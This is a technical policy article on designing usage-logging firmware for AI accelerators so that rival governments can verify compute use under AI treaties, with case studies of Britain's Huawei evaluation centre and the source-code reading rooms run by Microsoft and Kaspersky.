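# Making the usage-logging firmware of AI chips auditable to governments and inspectors who distrust one another

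## What usage-logging firmware does and who has to trust it

Usage-logging firmware is a small program inside an AI chip that keeps a signed record of how much computing the chip has done. Firmware is the low-level code that makes a device work, beneath the operating system and applications. The AI chips are accelerators, which are processors for the arithmetic of AI, and the best-known kind is the graphics processor (GPU) used in data centers. Training a leading AI model occupies thousands of accelerators for weeks or months, so the amount of computation is one of the few facts about an AI project that an outsider might be able to measure. A government could use the record to check that a company obeys a domestic rule, and treaty members could use it to check one another.

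The EU AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up most AI work. Yet *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the European, American and British approaches all rely on figures that companies report about themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. Of the eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), five include reporting of compute usage and four include on-chip verification mechanisms. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require its parties to accept continuous verification of total chip usage at declared sites, probably through some mix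 of cameras, human inspectors and on-chip mechanisms.

The on-chip part is still a proposal. Nvidia's H100, a common data-center GPU, contains counters for operations, memory accesses and power, but they were designed for debugging, and anyone with access to the firmware interfaces can reach them. Ansari considers adapted versions of these counters the cheapest route to metering and the weakest against a determined adversary. Ansari's paper rates metering fit for a treaty as "requires R&D", meaning that no working prototype exists. It cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, and 4 more years before enough chips include the metering.

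### From counter to signed entry

An AI accelerator might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A circuit beside its arithmetic units counts these operations and keeps a running total in a hardware register called a usage counter. At that rate, the total rises by 1.44 × 10¹⁸ in an hour. The logging firmware then reads the register, subtracts the previous hour's reading, and writes a log entry with a serial number, the time and the difference.

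Next the firmware ties the entry to its predecessor by means of a hash. A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same data always give the same string, the smallest change gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. If uₙ is the usage in entry n and tₙ is the time, the firmware computes

hₙ = H(n, tₙ, uₙ, hₙ₋₁)

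so that every hash depends on all the entries before it. An owner who wanted to lower the figure in entry 40 would change h₄₀, which would no longer agree with entry 41, and would have to rebuild the whole chain from there.

A digital signature prevents this rebuilding. The chip signs hₙ with a private key, a secret number that should never leave the chip, and the inspector holds the matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. To alter an old entry, the owner would therefore need new signatures on that entry and every later one.

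Finally, the owner hands over the log. The inspector checks the signatures, recomputes the chain, adds up the entries from all the chips and compares the total with the work the owner declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this compute accounting. The owner tries to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few to hide a violation. The owner need not reveal everything at once. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) explains that a hash commits its sender to data without disclosing it, so an inspector can collect many hashes and later ask to see the data behind a few.

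A chain of this kind does not reveal whether entries are missing from its end, so an owner could present last month's copy as the current one. For a similar set of records, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the chip keep a protected count of the records it has made. The inspector sends a new random number, and the chip signs the count together with that number so that the owner cannot reuse an old answer.

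This cryptography cannot show whether uₙ was true when the firmware wrote it. If the firmware recorded only half the real usage, the hashes would still link and the signatures would still verify. The log's value therefore depends on the firmware and how it got onto the chip.

The vendor, the company that designs the chip, writes the firmware as source code, which is text in a language such as C or Rust that programmers can read. A compiler translates the source into a binary, the machine code that the chip runs. People can read a binary only with great effort, because most of the names and comments that explained the source are gone. The vendor signs the binary with its own key and ships it.

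In secure boot, a small part of the chip called the root of trust starts first when the chip powers on, and it checks the vendor's signature before any other firmware may run. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a design study for monitoring hardware on AI chips, adds rollback protection, which makes the chip refuse firmware versions older than a number stored in its secure memory. Without it, an owner could reinstall an old release with a known flaw. The root of trust also takes a measurement, a hash of the firmware it is about to start. The chip can send its measurements to an outside party in a signed report called an attestation, and the recipient compares them with the reference value, the measurement that approved firmware should give.

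Baker and colleagues note that in typical secure boot, the hardware vendor approves the firmware. Secure boot therefore blocks firmware that the vendor hasn't signed, but the chip will still run a dishonest program if the vendor has signed it.

### The parties and their fears

Besides the vendor, the scheme involves a host and an inspector. The host is the state or firm that owns the chips and whose use the log records. The inspector is the government or international body that relies on the log. AI developers who compete with the host also have a stake, as do the vendor's competitors, who may have to open their own chips to the same scrutiny.

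The inspector fears firmware that undercounts usage to benefit the host. Such firmware could log accurately for years and omit a share of the operations only after a prearranged pattern of data passed through the chip, so routine tests would find nothing wrong.

The host worries instead that the firmware could leak its secrets, because the firmware runs next to the host's models and data and has a legitimate channel to a foreign government. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) sets two requirements for a device that monitors a data center's network links, and both also apply to a log. The monitored party must be unable to hide significant amounts of information in what it passes on, and the monitoring party must be unable to extract the other's secrets. The host also fears that the firmware could contain a hidden off switch.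 Some proposals would openly let an authority disable chips remotely, and Ansari expects many states to reject that power as a single point of geopolitical leverage. Firmware that could do the same covertly would be worse. Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026 that cloud providers outside the United States must use its monitoring software to prove where their GPUs are, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. This gives hosts a new reason to think about vendors' access to installed chips.

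Rival firms risk having their trade secrets exposed by the audit itself. Harack and colleagues observe that leading chip designers such as Nvidia and leading manufacturers such as TSMC owe part of their lead to these secrets, and that their home states would treat exposure as an economic and perhaps a military risk. Baker and colleagues offer the partial answer that spies have reportedly already stolen much of the leading AI chip designs, so deliberate disclosure may do less harm than it seems. This won't reassure a firm whose secrets have reached only one competitor, since disclosure could still reveal them to the others.

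Chip buyers ordinarily settle such worries by trusting the vendor. The vendor's word doesn't settle them here, because every vendor is subject to some government. Suppose American inspectors examine a Chinese data center. If its accelerators come from Huawei, the inspectors have cause to suspect an undercount, because Huawei answers to the same state as the host. If they come from Nvidia, which answers to the inspectors' own government, the host has cause to suspect espionage. Competing firms would have to take a rival's word about the rival's own product.

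Vendors' statements have also come into doubt in practice. *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* (קאהאן, 2026), a report on the Israeli news site ynet, says that according to a US member of Congress, Nvidia representatives privately admitted that the company can track the location of its AI chips, contrary to its public position. This is one politician's account of private conversations, but a host that hears it can hardly treat a public denial as evidence about what firmware does.

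A chipmaker's good faith would not be enough either, because Intel and AMD were presumably trying to build secure products and their products still had vulnerabilities. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who in 2020 broke an Intel security module that held a high certification. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technology.

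### How a treaty differs from ordinary computer security

Most computer security assumes that at least one party can be trusted. A cloud customer who distrusts the cloud operator can rely on the chip vendor, whose hardware encrypts the customer's data so that the operator can't read it. A chip designer who distrusts the factory can check the finished chips against the original design.

Under a treaty, these supports may all fail together. Baker and colleagues consider a coordinated government effort in which hardware designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users "may all collude against a separate Verifier", their term for the inspector. Several of the security experts they interviewed said this was far from the threats they usually plan for. The possibility of collusion rules out many standard shortcuts. An inspector who could trust on-chip counters would not need power meters to estimate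 computation, and one who could trust the designer would not need to check the finished chip against its design. Even the reference value for an attestation normally comes from the designer, who may be part of the collusion.

Scher and Thiergart assume that attempts to cheat come from patient, well-resourced states that have the chips in their own buildings and can take them apart. A treaty can partly compensate for this by allowing measures that no ordinary customer could demand, especially on-site inspection.

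Some researchers conclude that inspectors should avoid depending on any processor that both sides must trust. Cankaya and colleagues do this by using optical splitters that let each side watch the other's equipment. They cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single technique for checking a chip's design and fabrication gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. This is a serious argument, and Baker and colleagues share much of its pessimism about current chips. They doubt that the security features of this generation or the next will hold. They still include on-chip mechanisms as one of six layers of verification, because with every other layer inspectors must infer from outside what a chip is doing, which leaves room for imprecision and evasion. On this view, a log from inside the chip is worth having if an audit can give inspectors reason to believe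 it, and worth backing up with other evidence even then.

### The chain of claims

Baker and colleagues describe the security of a whole system layer by layer, from applications down to hardware. At each layer, somebody must disclose the design, confirm that the disclosed design is the real one, test it for flaws and fix them. For logging firmware, this means an audit must establish six claims.

1. The specification is right. The written account of what the firmware must do has to cover the cases that matter. A 64-bit counter, for example, overflows at about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ and starts again from zero, which the accelerator described above would reach in under 13 hours. A specification that called for one reading a day would lose more than half of the usage, and firmware that followed it perfectly would undercount.
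2. The source code meets the specification. Programmers make mistakes, and a skilled one can make a deliberate flaw look like a mistake.
3. The binary came from that source. Reviewers read source code, but the chip never runs it.
4. The chip runs that binary. This has to hold on every chip and at all times, including the hours when nobody is asking for an attestation. Baker and colleagues warn that in secure boot firmware vouches for itself, so malicious firmware might conceal its own presence.
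5. The silicon behaves as described. The counter must count every operation it should, and the private key must stay secret. Scher and Thiergart point out that whoever extracts a chip's private key can forge its reports of location, and the same theft would let a host sign any usage figure it liked.
6. Later updates do not undo any of this. A vendor that can replace the firmware next month can void an audit that it passed today.

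The order runs from an idea to a working device, but much of the evidence depends on the system's lower layers. Harack and colleagues hold that inspectors must typically verify digital systems "from the ground up". An attestation, for instance, can be trusted only as far as the silicon that produces it.

The same six claims can also serve the host if the specification states that the firmware sends out only the agreed entries and cannot stop the accelerator. The host and the inspectors could then examine the same program, each side checking for the faults that concern it.

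A single failure is enough to make the usage log wrong. For example, reviewers from several countries could approve source code that correctly implements a sound specification, calculating each hour's usage as the new reading minus the old. If somebody has altered the compiler on the vendor's build machine to add one instruction that shifts the result one binary place to the right, the chip will log half the actual usage, even if its hardware is sound and its firmware is never updated. The chip would still be running the binary that the vendor published, and the binary's measurement would match the reference value, because the vendor computed that value from the altered binary.

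If a host runs 10,000 of these accelerators for 50 days, they perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the European threshold. The operations recorded in the log total 8.6 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold, even though every hash and signature in the log is valid.

A host that intends to cheat will look for the claim with the weakest support, so strong evidence for five of the claims cannot make up for thin evidence on the sixth. Baker and colleagues argue similarly that a verification regime as a whole is about as likely to catch a violation as its weakest part is. Small doubts also add up, so an inspector who is 95 percent sure of each claim, and whose doubts are independent of one another, can be only about 74 percent sure that all six hold.

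## Specifying the firmware and keeping it small

Auditors have to agree on what the firmware should do before they read its source code. Without a specification that covers every situation the program can encounter, nobody can say what counts as a fault. Suppose the firmware writes no log entry when the accelerator suddenly loses power. The vendor and the inspector may disagree about whether this is normal or a loophole, and reading more of the code won't resolve that. A specification also gives rivals something to negotiate over, since officials who can't read C can still debate a two-page list of requirements.

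Small gaps in a rule's wording can let a host evade it. The European threshold counts floating-point operations, but accelerators also calculate with integers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives an H100's speed as 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit integers. If the specification required the firmware to count only floating-point operations, a host could move part of its work to integers and reduce its logged usage without breaking any rule.

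A mathematical proof does not make up for a poor specification. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, proved that its code does what its specification requires. Heiser (2026) explains in *seL4* that this does not show the specification is good, because people's expectations of a program are informal and no proof can capture them all. The developers partly addressed this by proving that the specification has particular properties, such as confidentiality.

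Many security-critical programs have no requirements specification. *Shedding Light on Static Partitioning Hypervisors for Arm-based Mixed-Criticality Systems* (2023) compares four systems built around hypervisors, which are programs that divide one computer among several operating systems, and finds that none supplied one. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, has a specification for its boot code. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification sets out separate procedures for cold resets, warm resets, resets after an update and resets of unknown cause. A logger's specification needs the same detail, because log entries are most easily lost or repeated during a restart.

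### Why size matters

The trusted computing base is usually much larger than the program people have in mind. Biggs (2018) points out that any code running in a processor's privileged mode, with unrestricted access to the hardware, can bypass security. If the logger ran as an ordinary program under Linux, the inspector would have to trust the Linux kernel as well, including the parts unrelated to logging.

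| Software | Lines of code | Faults expected at 1–3 per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Linux 7.2, a general operating system | over 43 million | 43,000–129,000 |
| Xen, a hypervisor with most features switched off | 67,342 | 67–202 |
| OpenTitan, hardware-control functions only (2020) | about 15,000 | 15–45 |
| seL4, a verified kernel | 14,758 | 15–44 before any proof |
| Bao, a small hypervisor | 8,423 | 8–25 |

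Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026) gives the Linux figure, and the hypervisor study counted Xen, seL4 and Bao. OpenTitan is an open-source root-of-trust design, and Google's *OpenTitan at One Year* (2020) gives the size of the functions that the design's software uses to control the hardware. The fault rate is a rule of thumb that Heiser cites. Applying it to all of Linux somewhat overstates the faults on any one machine, since no single machine uses all of Linux's drivers, but Linux and Bao differ by a factor of several thousand, so the comparison would hold even if the estimate were far off.

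The work of checking a program grows faster than its size. According to Heiser, formal verification effort rises with the square of the specification's size, so a specification twice as long takes about four times the work. The first proof of seL4 took 11 person-years for 8,500 lines of C. Human review of small firmware takes much less work. Two consultants from the security firm NCC Group (2023) spent 30 person-days on Caliptra's boot code and runtime firmware. Under a treaty each party would want its own review, so five delegations might need 150 person-days, which is still practical, though five independent reviews of Linux would not be.

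The trusted base includes the firmware, the hardware it runs on, and the compiler that produced its binary. Even when the firmware is short, the hardware can take far longer to check. OpenTitan, for example, has more than 446,000 lines of SystemVerilog, a language for describing and testing circuits. The compiler may also have several hundred thousand lines.

### An example logger

Consider a logger that wakes once per interval. In interval i it reads the value cᵢ from the usage counter and forms an entry

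eᵢ = (i, bᵢ, tᵢ, cᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

where tᵢ is the time and bᵢ is the boot number, which rises by one whenever the chip starts. It then computes hᵢ = H(eᵢ), signs hᵢ with the chip's private key k to produce the signature σᵢ, and sends out eᵢ and σᵢ. The entry holds the raw reading, and the inspector does the subtraction that turns readings into usage. This takes one calculation out of the code that everybody has to trust.

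Let R(t) be the value of the usage counter at time t, b(t) the boot number at that time, and Δ the length of an interval. The specification consists of five properties, each precise enough for a computer-checked proof.

1. Accuracy: cᵢ = R(tᵢ). Every logged value equals the register's content at the stated time. This protects the inspector from an undercount and the host from an overcount.
2. Completeness: for every moment t when the accelerator has power, there is an entry i with bᵢ = b(t) and 0 ≤ t − tᵢ ≤ Δ. The logger must write an entry at each start, before the accelerator does any work, and at least one more in every interval after that. This protects the inspector from missing hours.
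3. Order: if the logger writes entry i before entry j, then i < j and bᵢ ≤ bⱼ, even if the chip restarts in between. This protects the inspector from a host that would use a restart to obtain two versions of the same hour and hand over the smaller one.
4. Confidentiality: (eᵢ, σᵢ) = F(i, bᵢ, tᵢ, cᵢ, hᵢ₋₁, k) for one fixed function F. Two runs with the same declared inputs give the same output, whatever models or data the accelerator holds. This protects the host's secrets. Many signature methods also mix in a random number, which could carry a hidden message, so the choice of method matters.
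5. Passivity: if A(t) is the state of the accelerator's workloads, A(t) is the same with the logger as without it. This protects the host from sabotage and from a covert off switch.

This logger is passive, unlike more ambitious proposals. Petrie and Aarne include control over the accelerator among their design goals so that a developer can make binding promises about future use. Recording past use does not require that control, and a host can more easily accept a device without it.

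To keep entries in order, the logger must save its latest entry in memory that survives a power cut before signing it, a requirement that a loose specification would miss. If it signed entry 413 and lost power before saving it, it would later produce a different entry with the same number. After a restart, the logger must sign the saved entry again.

Three entries illustrate the properties. The accelerator again runs at up to 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the interval is one hour, and the 64-bit register returns to zero after about 18.447 × 10¹⁸ operations. The table gives readings and usage in units of 10¹⁸ operations.

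| i | Boot | Time | Reading | Usage since the last entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412 | 7 | 09:00 | 17.800 | (starting point) |
| 413 | 7 | 10:00 | 0.793 | 0.793 − 17.800 + 18.447 = 1.440 |
| 414 | 8 | 10:40 | 0.000 | unknown, at most 0.960 |

At 10:00 the reading is lower than it was an hour earlier, but the boot number has not changed, so the register must have overflowed. The inspector adds 18.447 to the difference between the two readings and gets 1.440. The answer is unambiguous because the accelerator cannot do enough work in an hour to overflow the register twice.

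At 10:30 the power fails. The chip restarts at 10:40, and its register begins again at zero. The inspector can see from the boot number that the chip restarted and that the work done after 10:00 went unrecorded. Without that number, the inspector would mistake the reset for another overflow and calculate 17.654 × 10¹⁸ operations in 40 minutes, more than twelve hours' work at top speed.

The accelerator had done 0.720 × 10¹⁸ operations in that half hour, but the inspector can't recover that figure from the log. The inspector can instead count the whole 40 minutes against the host at top speed, or 0.960 × 10¹⁸ operations. Without some such rule, a host could cut the power every 59 minutes and present an almost empty log. Weiss and Schulz (2026), in *CTTE*, apply a similar principle to a circuit that records a processor's instructions. Their circuit flags each lost message, because a single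 unreported loss would invalidate every conclusion drawn from the recording.

Assuming that a chip ran at top speed during every gap in its log is hard on an honest host whose machines often fail. Petrie and Aarne note that Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,000 H100s, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or about once every 2.8 hours. If each interruption had restarted every chip and wiped out half an hour of readings, about 18 percent of the running time would have gone unrecorded. With one-minute intervals between readings, the share falls to 0.3 percent. An entry and its signature take up about 125 bytes, so a minute-by-minute log would come to about 65 megabytes per chip per year. However, it would be less confidential, because it would show an inspector much more about how the host's work varies over time.

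Better hardware would simplify the specification. An 80-bit register would take about 96 years to overflow at this speed, so the inspector could drop the overflow rule. Baker and colleagues suggest another large counter, which would advance on every clock cycle the chip runs without properly signed firmware. This would close a gap in the log that no firmware can close by itself, since a logger cannot record hours when it isn't running.

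### Choices that keep the program small

A program with one fixed job needs little code. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, gets much of its simplicity from fixing in advance how each device will share its memory, processor time and network capacity. Heiser reports that a second-year student wrote its driver for one network controller in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. Most components in one LionsOS design have fewer than 500 lines. The example logger's main loop could plausibly be as short, although the hash and signature functions would add more code unless dedicated circuits handled them.

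Even if the logger's job is fixed, it is safer to keep its code in updatable firmware, provided that no one party controls the updates. A mistake in unchangeable code lasts as long as the chip. Baker and colleagues mention flaws in Apple's boot memory that no electronic update could repair. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* specification describes a first stage in read-only memory that nobody can update after manufacture. According to Google's copy of the document, this is why the stage is kept "as simple as possible". It does some minimal setup, checks the signature on the next stage and starts it.

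Many programs request memory from a pool called the heap while they run and release it later. Reviewers then have to consider what happens when memory runs out or when the program uses memory it has already released. Log entries all have the same length, so the logger can reserve its memory in advance instead of using a heap. The seL4 kernel also has no heap, so it cannot run out of memory.

Attackers can exploit a parser, which is code that interprets data from outside, because they choose the data. In a buffer overflow, for instance, an input longer than the space reserved for it overwrites neighboring memory. The logger mostly sends data, but it must accept the random number an inspector uses to check that an answer is fresh. It can copy exactly 32 bytes and hash them without interpreting them. The specification would list this number among its declared inputs.

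Memory-safe programming languages remove another group of errors. The Rust compiler rejects most code that could read or write outside its own memory. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK* pairs a small boot program with a toolkit in Rust. However, Rust does not prevent mistakes or malice in the logic, so a program that halved every reading would compile without a warning.

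Keeping the logger small achieves little if other firmware can access its memory. A small verified kernel could separate programs that share a processor. It would have to control their processor time as well as their memory access, because a program that monopolized the processor could stop the logger from writing its entries. A version of seL4 can limit each program's share of processor time, but Heiser doesn't expect its proof to be finished until 2027.

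### Where the logger should run

The quickest way to deploy a logger is to add it to a processor that the accelerator already has. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small cores based on RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. Some of them form the GPU System Processor, which manages the chip. Petrie and Aarne see clear advantages in using these cores, which sit on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic units, where tampering is difficult, and can observe the chip's state directly. A firmware update could reach accelerators already in use.

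The difficulty is that the logger would share the GPU System Processor with other privileged firmware. That processor "has full access to everything in the GPU", including the circuits that control its memory, so the other firmware could alter a reading or copy parts of the host's model into the log. The inspector and the host would both have to trust that firmware, and the vendor would have to show it to them, although it may reveal how the chip works. Petrie and Aarne say that Nvidia appears to have formally verified security logic on these cores, but they still expect auditors to find firmware on a proprietary chip harder to check than a dedicated processor.

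Running the logging firmware on a separate processor keeps it apart from most of these other components. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed putting an open-source processor next to each accelerator, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The chip's owner could compile the firmware from public source code and would review any information before it left the site. The design is called FlexHEG, and its later version calls this component the Guarantee Processor. The processor can be smaller and simpler than an accelerator because it doesn't have to be nearly as fast. It also contains none of the circuits that give an accelerator its commercial edge, so its designers could publish its design without exposing trade secrets.

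Petrie and Aarne want outsiders who trust neither the designer nor the manufacturer to be able to audit the Guarantee Processor. It should have

- secure boot with rollback protection;
- cryptographic circuits that do not leak secrets through their timing or power use;
- a reliable clock and a secure source of random numbers;
- protection against voltage glitches, which are brief disturbances of the power supply that can make a security check pass wrongly;
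- enough storage for months of logs.

Inspectors could compare published designs with scans of randomly chosen chips, which would help to rule out backdoors. Having processors from several makers vote on each result would also help. Ideally, the processor could also repeat the work of one of the 192 computing blocks on Nvidia's Blackwell chip to test a developer's claims about a workload. The example logger does not run such tests, and a processor built only for logging could be much simpler.

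Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing the processor would take 10 to 40 person-years. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that developers could extend OpenTitan or Caliptra instead of starting from scratch. Deployment would take longer than design. Petrie and Aarne allow 1 to 4 years to build the changes into the leading accelerators and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier AI development.

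Ansari objects that a single Guarantee Processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has worked out how much performance would be lost by passing all the accelerator's traffic through it. The performance loss hardly matters for a logger, which reads a register and carries no traffic. The single point of failure does matter, and the risk extends beyond the processor. Baker and colleagues warn that an open root of trust could be a decoy with no working connection to the rest of the chip. Likewise, a Guarantee Processor that worked correctly could sign false numbers if the vendor's own circuits supplied them. The vendor would therefore have to open the usage counter and its connection to the processor as well. Ansari recommends adapted counters for near-term domestic rules, where cloud providers cooperate, and enclosed processors where the stakes are higher. For a treaty between rivals,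 the separate processor seems worth waiting for.

### Whether so simple a log is useful

Inspectors can't tell from operation totals what the operations were for. Petrie and Aarne imagine a developer who claims to use 80 percent of a data center's computing for inference (running finished models) and 20 percent for training, when the whole site is working on one training run. The developer could also pass off successive parts of a long run as unrelated projects. The example logger would produce the same entries whether or not the developer's account was true.

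Inspectors can check some rules using only the total number of operations. A training run can't use more operations than all the chips involved performed, so the logs of a small site can show that no run there crossed a threshold. This doesn't work at large sites, because 100,000 of these accelerators would pass 10²⁵ operations in less than three days.

Petrie and Aarne sketch a more detailed log that follows the data from chip to chip. The processor beside each accelerator keeps a list of every chip whose work may have influenced its data, with an operation count for each, and attaches the list to whatever it sends. The receiving processor merges the lists and keeps the highest count for each chip. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and passes the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. The merged list gives the correct total of 3,000, whereas adding B's total of 3,000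 to A's own 2,000 would count A's operations twice and give 5,000. For a million chips, the list takes up about 30 megabytes.

Such a log could show how much computation went into a particular model, which is close to what the European rule requires. But the firmware would lose much of the simplicity that made it auditable, because it would have to interpret lists from other chips, handle the accelerator's traffic and account for data that enters from outside.

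A simpler improvement is to log a few more hardware counters. The H100's counters for memory accesses, power and traffic between chips would each add one reading to the log entry. A host that misreports its work would then have to make several readings match its false account. Ansari cites classifiers that recognize AI training from such signals with 95 percent accuracy, but no one has systematically tested them against hosts that disguise their work. The inspector would also learn more about the host's methods from each added reading.

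Even the plain log is useful in two ways. Its regular entries show that a chip is still present and working, much like the "all OK" signal that Petrie and Aarne propose accelerators send so that inspectors can investigate any that stop sending it. The log also supplies the total for compute accounting. Baker and colleagues point out that a host that must state the computing behind each declared workload can match this total only by disclosing all its workloads. The developer in the 80 percent example would have to fabricate records of a great deal of inference, and the inspector could ask to rerun a sample of it on a computer that both sides trust. The inspector's software then does the complicated analysis, so people can correct a mistake in it and analyze the old logs again.

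## Letting rivals read the source code

Once the parties agree on a specification, each needs reason to believe that the source code meets it. The obvious way to check is to read the code. The vendor can publish it, let chosen visitors read it in a supervised room, or give it to an independent laboratory that reports only its findings.

| Arrangement | Who sees the source | Tests and copies | What a reader can tell others |
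|---|---|---|---|
| Open publication | Anyone | Any tool, unlimited copies | Everything, down to the faulty line |
| Reading room | Visitors the vendor accepts | Approved tools on the vendor's machines, no copies to take home | A general verdict, within a confidentiality agreement |
| Independent laboratory | The laboratory's staff | Whatever the contract allows, often including hardware | Its findings, usually after the vendor has fixed them |

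If the firmware is published and a Chinese engineer finds a fault in it, an American engineer can look at the same line and confirm it. This is harder if inspectors may only view the code in a reading room and cannot take a copy, because the vendor can deny the fault and governments that did not visit must decide whom to believe. A laboratory can review the code and publish its findings, as NCC Group did for Caliptra, but then everyone has to trust the laboratory. Rival states could each appoint their own laboratory, provided that every laboratory receives the same code.

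### Britain's Huawei centre

The fullest public record of the laboratory arrangement comes from Britain. In November 2010 the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. Its staff examined the equipment Huawei sold to British telephone networks. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, directed their work. From 2014 an Oversight Board supervised the centre. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked that the centre could operate independently of Huawei's head office.

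HCSEC had 38 staff at the end of 2018. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*, they completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to network operators. Many were elementary, such as default passwords. One 4G base station contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A later release had only six copies, but it still appeared to contain code vulnerable to ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006.

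Huawei's rules required programmers to copy data with a safe function, which takes the size of the destination as an extra input and won't write past its end. But in a number of places, a line elsewhere redefined the safe function's name, so the compiler dropped the size and substituted the ordinary, unsafe function. Anyone reading the main program would have seen safe calls, even though the binary lacked the protection. The board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of correcting it.

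HCSEC also spent years trying to show that the source code it was reading matched the products Huawei shipped. It had to build a product from the source and get a binary equivalent to the shipped one. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* traces the first failure, in 2011, to Huawei's head office sending only the source for features that British operators had bought. Huawei seems to have supplied the full code only from 2017. Even then, its build machines held leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its compilers could produce different output from the same source. By 2018 HCSEC had matched only one product, in a version that no British operator could install. It matched eight builds in 2019, and the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* records eight more for 2020.

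In 2018 the board said it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently reduced the risks, as quoted in ITPro's *UK gov*. It repeated that judgment in its next two reports. HCSEC's work did give the operators a good understanding of the weak points in their networks, and the NCSC could have directed repairs itself in an emergency. The NCSC also concluded that the flaws came from poor engineering, not interference by the Chinese state. That is plausible, since the flaws were widespread and mostly crude, but reading the code could hardly have settled the question. A saboteur could have used an existing flaw, and a planted one would have looked much like the rest.

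HCSEC depended on Huawei in ways that a treaty laboratory should not depend on a vendor. In 2020 a contractual matter limited the NCSC's choice of products for HCSEC to examine, and six of nine hardware deliveries arrived late. New American sanctions caused more serious trouble. The NCSC explained that year that they could stop Huawei from sending designs and binaries to HCSEC, because HCSEC belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary. Huawei and the NCSC kept it running by moving it into a separate company that November. The NCSC also warned that if Huawei replaced American chip-design tools with its own, it might be impossible to trust the resulting equipment. A laboratory examining Huawei's AI accelerators could face both problems from the start, so a treaty would have to exempt such laboratories from its members' export controls.

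Much of HCSEC's difficulty came from the amount and variety of code. In 2019 Britain's four operators ran five versions of one 5G base station, and each version needed its own analysis. HCSEC had no evidence that other countries used the same versions, so it could not use anyone else's reviews. Reviewers would avoid most of this work if the logger were only a few hundred lines long and identical in every country.

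### Microsoft's and Kaspersky's reading rooms

In January 2003, Microsoft announced its Government Security Program, which offered national governments controlled access to Windows source code (Microsoft 2003). NATO and a Russian government communications agency had signed up by then, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft to let national governments review source code* (2003). Countries under an American trade embargo could not join. The program now includes more than 100 agencies from over 40 countries and international organizations, according to Microsoft's *Government Security Program*.

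An agency usually begins with a read-only web portal, which Microsoft says can be used to look for vulnerabilities. The agency can then visit one of four centers for one day to two weeks. Microsoft's *Transparency Centers* describes a private network of dedicated machines, with software for analyzing binaries and any Microsoft-approved tools that visitors bring. Visitors can compare individual binaries with the shipped ones. Under Microsoft's *Program Overview*, access is free, but participants must be able to protect confidential information. Each government decides whether to reveal that it takes part. The program may reassure participating agencies, but it has produced little public evidence that could persuade anyone else.

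Two weeks is also very short for a product of that size. At 200 lines an hour, a reasonable pace for careful review, one person working eight-hour weekdays could review 16,000 lines in that time. That would cover the seL4 kernel, but Windows has tens of millions of lines. The example logger's main loop would take an afternoon to review, leaving most of the visit for its cryptographic functions and testing.

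The US Department of Homeland Security banned federal agencies from using products made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, because of its alleged ties to Russian intelligence. Kaspersky responded by offering its source code for independent review (Meyer 2017, *Kaspersky Really Wants People and Governments to Trust It Again*). It opened its first center for these reviews in 2018 and now lists thirteen. Visitors can read the source code of every product that runs on customers' own machines, compile it, and compare the result with the released software. In a comparison of 14 security vendors that Kaspersky summarizes, only three offered such centers.

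Kaspersky refuses entry to any intelligence or law enforcement agency that can carry out offensive cyber operations. This protects its other customers from a visitor looking for ways to attack them, but many of the most skilled government reviewers work for such agencies. The rule would probably exclude the NCSC, because its parent agency, GCHQ, also conducts offensive operations.

Kaspersky's centers did not prevent the US Commerce Department from banning sales of its antivirus software in June 2024, and its American center has since closed. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security based its *Final Determination* on Russia's jurisdiction over the company. It reasoned that Moscow could compel Kaspersky to cooperate, that the company's engineers could design vulnerabilities into the source code, and that its updates could deliver malicious code. It judged the company's proposed safeguards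 insufficient. These objections apply less to a logger, which doesn't need the full computer access or frequent updates that antivirus software does, but they would still apply if the vendor alone controlled the logger's updates.

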